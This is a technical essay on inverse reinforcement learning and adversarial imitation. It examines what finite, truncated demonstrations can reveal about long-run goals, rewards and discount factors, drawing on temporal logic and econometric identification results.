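# Learning long-run goals from finite demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

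## Demonstrations, horizons and three kinds of missing data

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from recordings of an expert, without a written statement of the goal. For example, an engineer might give a robot a ten-minute recording of good walking, from which it must learn to walk for as long as its owner wants, possibly indefinitely. Because the recording is finite, the designer of the learning method has to add something to it, usually an assumption about what the expert was trying to achieve or a chance for the robot to practise.

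Ten minutes is long for a demonstration. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), a four-legged A1 robot learned its way of moving from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd. The forward-walking clip for the humanoid in *HybridMimic* (2026) lasts seven seconds. Robots at work may have to keep going for much longer. In October 2026 a Figure 03 humanoid walked on a treadmill for nine days and covered about 560 km, as the Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파*. The walk was an endurance test of joints and drive train, and according to heise online's *Er läuft und läuft und läuft …* (2026) nothing is known about errors, so it is not evidence about imitation. But it lasted about 110,000 times as long as the seven-second clip.

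### States, rewards and objectives

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Each time step is one tick of the robot's controller, so ten minutes at an assumed 50 ticks a second is 30,000 steps. The state is everything about the present that affects what comes next, such as joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body. At each step the robot takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, and then transitions to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores a single step, say 1 while the robot is upright and 0 once it is on the ground.

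A demonstration contains the expert's states and actions but not the rewards. The expert does not have to be perfect. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert is trying to maximise some reward but may not succeed.

There are three common ways to add rewards up into an objective. A finite-horizon objective counts the next H steps and ignores the rest. A discounted objective counts every future step, but each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. The discounted return is then

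G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

An average-reward objective divides the total reward over the first T steps by T and lets T grow without limit, so the rewards in any finite stretch of steps do not affect the average. For the finite and discounted objectives, the value function gives the expected total reward from following a policy from a given state.

These objectives can give the same robot very different scores. Suppose a walker earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step and never gets up again. At 50 steps a second, it stays upright for about 20 seconds on average. Over a horizon of 100 steps, it collects an average of about 95 points out of 100. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no fixed horizon, it collects about 91 out of 100. Its long-run average reward is zero, compared with 1 for a walker that never falls.

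Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024) point out in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* that most applied work uses the discounted objective with no final step. They explain that a designer can then look for the best policy among stationary ones, which use the same rule at every step and so take much less memory than a separate rule for each step. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) sets up its infinite-horizon problem in the same way. A stationary policy also still applies if the robot runs past step 30,000, whereas a list of 30,000 rules, one per step, does not.

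One more quantity comes up constantly in this literature. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted expected number of times that the policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

For the unreliable walker and γ = 0.99, the upright states have a total occupancy of about 91 and the fallen ones about 9. The total over all states is always 1/(1 − γ), here 100, and Viano and colleagues multiply by 1 − γ so that the numbers form a probability distribution. A policy's value is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an older result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of the state s gives the probability of the action. So a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has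 matched the expert's behaviour, at least in states the expert visits. In a state with zero occupancy, the division is 0/0, so the measure does not determine the action.

### Three families of methods

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The designer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then picks the policy whose predictions most often match the expert's actions. The method needs recorded actions as well as states, but it needs no practice in the environment, which saves resources and, for a heavy robot, makes training safe. It is weak in states unlike any in the recordings. *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that the learned policy may output an arbitrary action in such a state, which can lead to more unfamiliar states and accumulating mistakes.

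Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then finds a policy that does well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an expert who acts optimally. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might include a collision or being in the middle lane. Their algorithm computes the expert's discounted feature totals from the demonstrations, which only need to record states. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is small. The resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward, though the learned weights may be wrong. Repeatedly computing the best policy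 requires either a model of the environment or a lot of practice in it. This is no longer true of all inverse reinforcement learning methods. Of the five works on the subject that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) list in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, the four most recent learn from fixed data.

Adversarial imitation trains a classifier and a policy against each other. The classifier learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy earns reward for pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. Most later methods are modelled on GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon, who show that it pushes the learner's occupancy measure towards the expert's. GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL could manage most of a standard set of simulated control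 tasks with 200 recorded transitions from four demonstrations, but took up to 25 million practice steps. The variant introduced in that paper cut the practice by a factor of about ten on average.

Replacing demonstrations with practice in this way can help a lot. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, reached the expert's level with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got past 60% of that level. Some of that gap comes from thinning the recordings. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied the set-up, kept only every twentieth step to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning is competitive when it gets the full recordings. On one of Ho and Ermon's tasks, a simple reaching arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL even with the thinned data.

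### How much value lies beyond the end of a recording

Suppose that a recording stops at step T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The part after the cut is worth at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). If every step earns the same reward, the share of the total that lies beyond the cut is therefore exactly γᵀ:

| Recording stops at step T | Most that the rest can be worth (γ = 0.99) | Share of the maximum |
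|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 229 | 10 | 10% |
| 458 | 1 | 1% |

Abbeel and Ng rearrange this to find how long a demonstration has to be. Keeping the truncation error below ε takes log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps, which is about 458 for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth adds only another 229 steps.

The percentages assume even rewards and can mislead when rewards are uneven. If a task gives no reward for the first 100 steps and 1 per step after that, all of its value lies beyond a cut at step 100. The value missing from a recording is γᵀ times the continuation value, which is the expected future reward from the state where the recording stops. Two recordings can look equally good up to the last frame but have very different continuation values if one ends with the robot balanced and the other with it starting to tip over.

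For a walking robot that takes 50 steps a second, the 458 steps that carry 99% of the weight at γ = 0.99 last about nine seconds. A ten-minute recording is then practically complete, since it leaves out less than one part in 10¹³⁰ of the value, but a fall in the eleventh minute would have almost no effect on the objective. Placing one hundredth of the weight beyond ten minutes requires a γ of about 0.99985. Whether a recording counts as short therefore depends on the discount factor as much as on its duration, and the demonstration does not specify a discount factor.

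Theorists can avoid the problem of truncation by letting the length of the recording be random. Viano and colleagues assume demonstrations whose lengths follow a geometric distribution, meaning that recording stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that the recording is still running at step t is then γᵗ, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. On average, the undiscounted sum over such a recording therefore equals the discounted sum over an endless one. With γ = 0.99 the average recording has 100 steps, but nothing is systematically missing, because about 37% of recordings run past step 100 and a few run very long. Engineers rarely collect data like this. Motion clips stop when the movement is over or the camera is off, so the late steps are missing from all of them.

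### Three shortages

A learner may fail because it had too few demonstrations, because the demonstrations were too short, or because they never included a state that the learner later reaches. People often attribute all three failures to a lack of data, but they need different fixes.

With too few demonstrations, the learner's estimates are noisy. Abbeel and Ng give a number that is enough for their method: with k features and a permitted failure probability δ, it suffices to have

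m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For ten features, γ = 0.99, δ = 5% and a permitted loss of 1 point out of 100, the guarantee requires about 1.2 million demonstrations. If the permitted loss is 10 points, about 12,000 are enough. These are worst-case figures, and working systems use far fewer. The guarantee is useful because it shows that the permitted loss affects the number of demonstrations much more than their length. Raising the loss from 1 point to 10 divides the required number by a hundred but only halves the required length, from 458 steps to 229.

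Short demonstrations are a separate problem, because recording the same stretch of time repeatedly doesn't show what happens later. If a motor overheats after forty minutes of walking, a thousand ten-minute recordings that all begin with a cold motor don't show how the expert copes. One very long recording can't, in general, replace many separate ones either, even though it contains many examples. Foster and colleagues explain that the steps within a recording depend on each other, so a cloned policy's rate of wrong predictions need not fall as the recordings get longer.

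Some states can remain unvisited no matter how many demonstrations there are or how long they run. For example, if an expert walker never falls, the demonstrations never show how to get up. More recordings of the same steady walking won't help, but a few that start with the expert lying on the floor would. In other cases, more of the same data is enough. Abbeel and Ng tested a simple copying rule on a grid of 16,384 squares. The rule repeats the expert's action in any square the expert visited during the demonstrations and moves at random elsewhere. Each demonstration began in a random square, so additional ones would eventually cover the grid.

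It is hard to tell from the data alone why a state-action pair is missing. The expert may have avoided it on purpose, or the recordings may have been too limited to include it. Ho and Ermon noticed that this ambiguity matters for methods that match occupancy measures. In a large environment, a finite sample contains almost none of the possible pairs, so a learner that matched the sample exactly would have to avoid all the others just because nobody had recorded them. Their classifier penalises such mismatches smoothly instead of forbidding them.

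No amount of recorded behaviour can fully determine the reward the expert was pursuing. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set has many members even when the learner knows the entire policy, which is the most that unlimited demonstrations in every state could supply. It includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, even one that causes the walker to fall over. Researchers call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited recordings of walking would show only what the expert does and leave open which of these rewards the expert was pursuing.

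## Which long-run goals a finite recording can test

A learner may be unable to check even a definite goal against a recording. Suppose an expert steers a patrol robot around a warehouse for 1,000 steps. The robot stops at its charger every 25 steps and keeps out of a fire in one corner. The expert might have wanted it to "never enter the fire", to "keep returning to the charger for ever", or both. If the robot had driven into the fire at step 412, the recording would have shown that the run broke the fire goal. But no finite recording can show that a run broke the charger goal, because a robot that has ignored the charger for 1,000 steps can still start visiting it at step 1,001.

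### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists encountered this difference when they tried to prove things about programs that never stop. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. If a run ends, its last state is repeated forever.

A property P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation β can repair:

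σ ∉ P ⟹ there is an i such that, for every β, σ₀…σᵢβ ∉ P

P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch α has some continuation that ends up in P:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

Avoiding the fire is a safety property, because once the robot enters the fire at step 412, nothing that happens later can undo the entry. Returning to the charger forever is a liveness property. Even if the robot sat in a far corner for the first 1,000 steps, the full run would satisfy the goal if those steps were followed by an endless patrol that visits the charger every 25 steps, and the same is true of any other first 1,000 steps.

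Confirming a goal is a separate matter from refuting it, and small changes of wording affect both:

| Goal | Can 1,000 steps refute it? | Can 1,000 steps confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the fire | Yes | No |
| Visit the charger at least once, at any time | No | Yes |
| Keep returning to the charger for ever | No | No |
| Never go more than 50 steps without a visit | Yes | No |
| Visit the charger within the first 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes |

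Adding a deadline turns the charger goal into a safety property, which makes it testable but also changes it. A robot that once takes 51 steps because an aisle is blocked misses the deadline but can still meet the original goal.

Many goals combine safety and liveness, such as avoiding the fire while returning to the charger infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every run that could, at each point, still be continued in a way that meets the goal. The liveness part excludes the runs among these that never meet it. A finite recording can therefore refute a mixed goal only by violating its safety part, which here is avoiding the fire.

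A recording shows what an expert did, which can differ from what the expert intended. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent on a grid that wind blows off course. The agent never completes its task, but an observer can still work out that it was trying to reach a yellow tile and avoid the red ones. If the patrol robot's expert can slip, an entry into the fire is strong evidence against the fire goal but doesn't refute it.

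### Average and discounted reward

Like the charger goal, long-run average reward does not depend on any finite stretch of behavior. Suppose each charger visit earns 1. A robot that keeps up its patrol averages 0.04 per step. Another robot patrols identically for 1,000 steps, visiting the charger 40 times, and then stays parked in a corner. Its average is 0.00004 after a million steps and zero in the limit.

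*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) calls average reward "underselective" because it ignores rewards earned in states that the robot passes through and never revisits. If a recording covers only the drive from the loading dock to the patrol route, even clumsy driving is optimal for average reward as long as the robot reaches the route.

A long enough finite recording nearly determines a run's discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 contributes at most 0.0043 points out of a possible 100. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, cover this case with a more general condition called uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that all runs sharing their first H steps get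 scores within ε of each other. They prove that a learner can get close to the best policy for any such objective from a finite number of samples. Their proof replaces everything after step H with an arbitrary repeated step, which changes no score by more than ε, and then applies a known algorithm for finite-horizon tasks. Uniform continuity is sufficient for this kind of learning but not necessary.

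Raising γ lengthens the opening stretch that carries 99% of the weight, from 458 steps at γ = 0.99 to about 4,600 at 0.999 and 46,000 at 0.9999. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) cites the result that the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1. Raising γ to make the distant future count therefore gradually brings back the problem with average reward. But lowering γ can select the wrong policy. In a small example from the same paper, all stationary policies have the same average, and discounting picks out the best one only if γ is above 10/11.

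### The argument that finite data cannot convey an endless goal

These facts suggest a general argument against learning endless goals from demonstrations:

1. A learner has finitely many demonstrations, and each one stops after finitely many steps.
2. An infinite-horizon goal depends on what happens after any stopping point. However long the recording, it has two possible continuations with very different scores.
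3. The learner has no information, apart from the recordings, about how the run would have continued or which goals the expert is likely to have.
4. Therefore the learner cannot tell whether the expert's behaviour meets the goal, or distinguish that goal from another that differs only after the recordings end.

Premise 2 fails under discounting, because once the recording is long enough, all of its continuations have nearly the same score. But choosing to discount is a decision about what the goal is, and the data neither support it nor count against it. If the expert cares whether the robot is still patrolling next month, a discount factor of 0.99 describes the wrong goal. Even with discounting, knowing a run's score under each candidate reward does not determine which reward the expert had.

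The argument applies only to goals conveyed by examples. An engineer can state an endless goal directly, such as "never enter the fire." I think premise 3 is the least accurate description of practice, since nobody builds a learner without assumptions.

### What a learner can guarantee when it already knows the goal

The difficulty remains even when the learner is given the goal. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for goals about time. Its formulas combine simple facts about a state with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). Keeping a pole upright is G up, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked when a learner can guarantee good performance on such a goal from a finite number of samples. The guarantee is that,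 with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

They proved this is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of opening steps always decides it. "Stay upright for 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the charger" and "never enter the fire" are not, even though a recording can refute the last one.

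Their small counterexample has three states. The robot starts in g and must eventually reach h. It has two actions, and each leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. In world A, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end q with probability p. In world B, the two actions are swapped. Each world's best policy succeeds with certainty, but the learner does not know which world it is in.

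Until the robot leaves g, its data look the same in both worlds. Any policy's chances of success in A and B add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. A learner that has seen no exit therefore has at most an even chance of being right in at least one of the worlds. The probability of seeing no exit in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the learner needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

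For δ = 0.1 this comes to 16 attempts if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every other non-finitary formula by labeling the states of a slightly larger pair of worlds so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h. They also ran existing algorithms on the three-state example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

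The learner in this theorem knows the formula and which states satisfy its terms, but not the transition probabilities. It observes sampled transitions and can return to the start at any time. The impossibility result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

The learner in the theorem has no expert to watch, so the theorem does not directly cover imitation. In the three-state example, a demonstration would solve the problem for a learner that knows the formula and knows that the expert is optimal, because it would only have to see which action the expert takes in g. The demonstration no longer helps if the learner must also infer the goal. An expert who wants to reach h in world A and one who wants to reach q in world B both take action 1 at every step. Their recordings are identical until the robot leaves g, and with p = 0.001 there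 is a 37% chance that it stays there for all 1,000 steps.

### What specification learners add

Researchers who infer temporal goals from demonstrations deny premise 3 by building in a prior, a ranking of goals that the learner holds before it sees any data. Many also avoid endless goals. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a specification is a set of acceptable recordings of a fixed length, so every recording either satisfies it or doesn't. The researchers wrote a small grammar that generated 930 candidate specifications. They gave zero probability to any candidate that the demonstrator satisfied less often than random actions would, and gave the rest equal prior probability.

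Their method then favours specifications that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour does. Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two candidates, and random actions satisfy one of them 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time. The stricter candidate is then 50⁵, or about 300 million, times as probable. In a test on a grid, five demonstrations were enough to recover the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The researchers left infinite horizons to future work. The score depends on the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy each candidate, and nobody can measure that fraction for a goal such as "keep returning to the charger for ever".

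A learner given only good examples needs some preference for strict goals. Otherwise, as *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) points out, it may return a tautology, such as "the robot is at the charger or it isn't", which fits every recording. But the strictest goal accepts only the recorded runs, so Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, combine strictness with a preference for concise formulas. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) instead restricts goals to combinations of things that must always hold, things that must happen eventually, and the order in which they happen.

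A preference for short descriptions can make a learner extrapolate. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) ranks tasks by the length of their encoding and can identify a task from one or two demonstrations, even incomplete ones. Its tasks are still set in episodes that end. For the patrol robot, a similar ranking would favour "keep returning to the charger for ever" over "keep returning for 1,000 steps, then do anything", because the second description has to include a step count. In plain LTL, even "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms. The ranking may well give the right answer here, but the recording fits both goals equally well, so the preference comes entirely from the prior.

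Newer methods search larger sets of formulas but still need such a preference or a limit. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) looks for the smallest LTL formula that fits recordings with faulty or missing entries. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm instead of fixed templates to build formulas in a truncated form of LTL. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the learner ask a teacher whether particular runs are acceptable. The learner picks runs on which two remaining formulas disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them. In tests with a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas, with an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten labelled runs when it could choose runs freely. The guarantee holds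 only if the target formula is within the learner's limits on size and depth.

Roy and Huang use a version of LTL for finite runs, in which "always" covers only the steps up to the end of the run. This can change what a formula means. "Always, eventually at the charger" is true exactly when the robot is at the charger on the last step. The patrol recording satisfies this formula because its fortieth visit falls on step 1,000, the last step. The same patrol would have failed if the camera had stopped one step earlier.

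### Extrapolating from stationary behaviour

A more direct reply to premise 3 is that the robot can't do just anything after step 1,000. Suppose the warehouse has 400 states, every action has a fixed outcome, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Some state must then repeat within the first 401 recorded states, after which the robot repeats the same loop forever. The 1,000-step recording is therefore enough to work out the whole endless run, including whether the robot keeps returning to its charger.

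This argument works only if the recorded state includes everything that matters. If the battery wears out a little on each lap, or the expert plans to stop at the end of a shift, two moments that look identical in the recording are different states. Adding a step counter to the state would distinguish them, but then no state would repeat and the argument would no longer apply.

When outcomes are random, a learner needs an assumption about long-run frequencies. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, Wu, Ke and Wu (2023) infer a reward for an expert who cares about the long-run average, so the designer doesn't need to know the expert's discount factor. Their method looks for the most random policy whose average features match the expert's. For the patrol robot, one of these averages might be the 4% of steps spent at the charger. The same calculation gives the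 reward weights, which are the multipliers that enforce the match.

One assumption is that every policy leads to a unique long-run distribution of states, whatever the starting point, and that every state has at least some fixed positive probability in that distribution. This rules out a permanent breakdown. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which concerns large populations of interacting agents, uses a similar assumption to justify learning from a single long recording. By the ergodic theorem, averages over the recording converge to the true long-run averages as its length goes to infinity.

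But 1,000 steps may not be enough, even with convergence in the limit. Suppose the patrol robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at each step and, once broken, the same chance of being repaired. In the long run, it spends half its time broken, and its average reward from the charger is about 0.02. Yet a 1,000-step recording that starts with the robot working has a 99.9% chance of showing no breakdown, in which case the estimated average would be 0.04.

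A learner can get a finite guarantee if it is also given a bound on how long such rare events take to appear. In the three-state example, 161 attempts are enough for δ = 0.1 if p is known to be at least 0.01. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) generalizes this by adding one parameter, the time that finite runs need to match the recurring behaviour of infinite ones with high probability. The number of samples is then polynomial in that time and the usual quantities. A finite state space is not enough by itself, as the three-state example shows.

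The recording gives only a weak bound on how often rare events happen. If the chance of a breakdown is the same at every step, 1,000 steps without one rule out rates above about 0.3% per step at 95% confidence, which still allows a breakdown every 334 steps on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million steps without a breakdown, or 17 hours at 50 steps a second. If the motor wears out with use, even those 17 hours provide little evidence about the following week.

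## What a recording that stops early reveals about the expert's reward

Suppose a learner has enough demonstrations to know exactly how often the expert takes each action in every state at every step up to T. The learner still can't work out the expert's reward, for two reasons. First, many rewards fit the same policy, as Ng and Russell showed, and this would be true even if the recording never stopped. Second, the expert may have made some of the recorded choices to influence what happens after step T.

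### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Reward shaping is the standard way to change a reward without changing behaviour. A designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state s and adds the following term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that Φ is 10 at the patrol robot's charger and 0 everywhere else. Driving onto the charger then adds 9.9 points to the reward. Driving off at the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the visit brings no net gain. Over T steps, the discounted added terms sum to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving an amount that depends only on where the robot started. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement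 learning*.

If the recording stops at step T, the shaped total still includes a term that depends on the final state. A recording that ends on the charger after 100 steps therefore scores 3.7 points more under the shaped reward than one that ends elsewhere but is equally good under the original reward. A learner that treats step 100 as the end of the task will prefer runs that finish at the charger, even though both rewards rank policies identically when the task never ends.

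Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. They assume an expert who receives a small bonus, with weight λ, for acting unpredictably. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state. This expert is more informative than one who always takes the best action, because the frequencies also reveal how much better one action is than another. But the learner can still pick any value function v it likes and find exactly one reward that fits:

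f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The rewards this formula gives for two choices of v differ only by a shaping term, averaged over next states, so shaping accounts for all the remaining freedom. In a warehouse with 400 squares and five actions, the reward has 2,000 numbers. The action probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 1,600 independent numbers, which leaves 400 free.

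Cao and colleagues study tasks of T steps in which the reward may change from step to step. They show that the learner can still choose a separate value function for every step before the last, even if it knows the reward for the final state.

### Current payoffs and the unrecorded future

Economists ran into the second problem when they studied people and firms. A panel is a dataset that follows the same people or firms over several periods, and it is short if it ends before they stop making decisions. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, asked what short panels reveal about payoffs, the economists' word for single-step rewards.

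They assume that the researcher knows the discount factor (β in economics), the transition probabilities and the distribution of the choice noise, a random change in each action's payoff that the decision-maker sees and the researcher doesn't. They also set the payoff of one reference action to zero in every state. This removes the freedom in the reward that comes from shaping, so any that remains comes from the recording stopping early.

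With the most common type of noise, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their values. This lets the researcher measure how good a state is from the choices made there. If someone rarely picks the reference action, the other actions must be much better, and the value of the state exceeds the value of committing to the reference action by −log p(reference), plus a constant. Applying this rule at every step from t + 1 to T gives the payoff of action a in state s at step t:

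u(s, a, t) = log[p(a|s, t)/p(reference|s, t)] + R − γᵀ⁺¹⁻ᵗ Σₓ d(x) V(x)

The first term is the log-odds at step t. The researcher can compute the correction R from the recorded choice probabilities at later steps. The last term contains the continuation values V(x) of the states x that the decision-maker may be in at step T + 1, when the recording has ended. Each V(x) is multiplied by d(x), which is how much taking action a instead of the reference action at step t raises the probability of ending up in x, if the decision-maker takes the reference action at every later step.

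No recorded choice determines the continuation value V(x). Arcidiacono and Miller prove that this leaves at most X − 1 quantities free, where X is the number of states the decision-maker can reach at step T + 1. The number is X − 1 rather than X because adding the same amount to every continuation value changes no choice.

Take a machine operator who decides at step T whether to maintain a machine. Maintenance leaves it sound at step T + 1, and skipping maintenance leaves it worn. With two end states, one quantity is free, namely the future benefit V(sound) − V(worn). Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the operator maintains the machine 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. Then

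2 = (payoff of maintaining − payoff of skipping) + 0.9 × (V(sound) − V(worn))

This equation fits an operator who enjoys the work, with a payoff difference of 2 and no future benefit. It also fits an operator who dislikes the work, with a payoff difference of −2.5, but gains a future benefit of 5, because −2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2. A million recordings of step T would make the estimate of 88% more precise, but they would not show which explanation is correct.

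A learner could set all the continuation values to zero and treat step T as the end. In the example, that means deciding that the operator enjoys the work. Arcidiacono and Miller call the approach's limitation "crippling" because the estimated payoffs depend on an arbitrary choice whose meaning changes with the length of the panel.

The theorem counts the free quantities but doesn't measure how much they matter. If the two end states differ in value by 5, the unrecorded future can shift the payoff estimate for a choice made 50 steps before step T by at most 0.02 when γ = 0.9 and at most 3.0 when γ = 0.99. The shift is zero whenever both actions lead to the same end states with the same probabilities. Payoffs early in a long recording can therefore be almost determined while the final ones remain undetermined, if the expert discounts steeply or early choices stop affecting which end state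 is reached.

### Which predictions survive

The two explanations of the operator's behaviour agree about some new situations and disagree about others:

| Situation at step T | Enjoys the work (2 now, 0 later) | Works for the future (−2.5 now, 5 later) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 88% maintain | 88% maintain |
| One-off bonus of 1 point for maintaining | 95% | 95% |
| Maintenance succeeds only half the time | 88% | 44% |
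| The owner will scrap the machine at T + 1 in any case | 88% | 8% |

The bonus adds 1 to the log-odds under both explanations because the operator faces the same future as before. The last two rows change how maintenance affects the future. Halving the success rate cuts the discounted benefit from 4.5 to 2.25, which matters only to an operator who was working for that benefit.

*Identifying dynamic discrete choice models off short panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2020) shows that short panels determine how people would choose under a temporary policy change that affects payoffs, even though the payoffs remain unknown. The data generally don't determine how people would choose if the transition probabilities changed. The effect of a permanent bonus is harder to predict than that of a one-off bonus, because a permanent bonus also changes the continuation values, by an amount that depends on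 how often the operator would earn it after step T.

A robot can therefore copy the operator successfully in the same factory with either reward. But in a factory where repairs often fail, or where the machines are about to be scrapped, what the robot does depends on which reward it uses.

### Why the discount factor stays open

So far the researcher has known that γ is 0.9, but the recording doesn't contain this number. Even an observer who knew that maintaining took 2.5 points off the operator's reward would learn only that the discounted benefit is 4.5. That could be a benefit of 5 with γ = 0.9 or, for example, a benefit of 9 with γ = 0.5.

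An endless recording would not determine the expert's reward either, even in a stationary model, where payoffs and transition probabilities never change. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that fits for any discount factor γ the learner chooses. When γ = 0, the reward is λ log π(a|s) + v(s), which describes an expert who ignores the future and values each action according to how often he or she takes it. Some existing methods come close to this assumption without stating it. In a common version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a run grows exponentially with its total reward, and Cao and colleagues point out that this treats the expert as short-sighted.

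*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) counts 2JK equations for 2JK + J + 1 unknowns in a stationary model with J states and K actions. Fixing the payoff of one action in every state adds J equations, which leaves the model one short. Fixing the discount factor is the natural way to supply the last equation, so most applied studies assume a value for it, usually between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate it often find lower values.

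The missing equation can come from an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some variable affects future payoffs but not the current one. For example, a repair might cost the same in two workshops that differ only in how long their machines last afterwards. If operators repair machines more often in one workshop, the difference must come from future payoffs, and its size indicates how much the operators care about the future.

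Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how underdetermined such models are. They also proposed an exclusion restriction that can identify a single discount factor. The restriction applies to a "current value", which compares taking the action of interest now and the reference action next with taking the reference action both times. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, object that people rarely consider such plans, so the restriction is hard to defend in an application.

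They put the restriction on the payoffs themselves instead. The discount factor must then solve

difference in log-odds = γ · D(γ)

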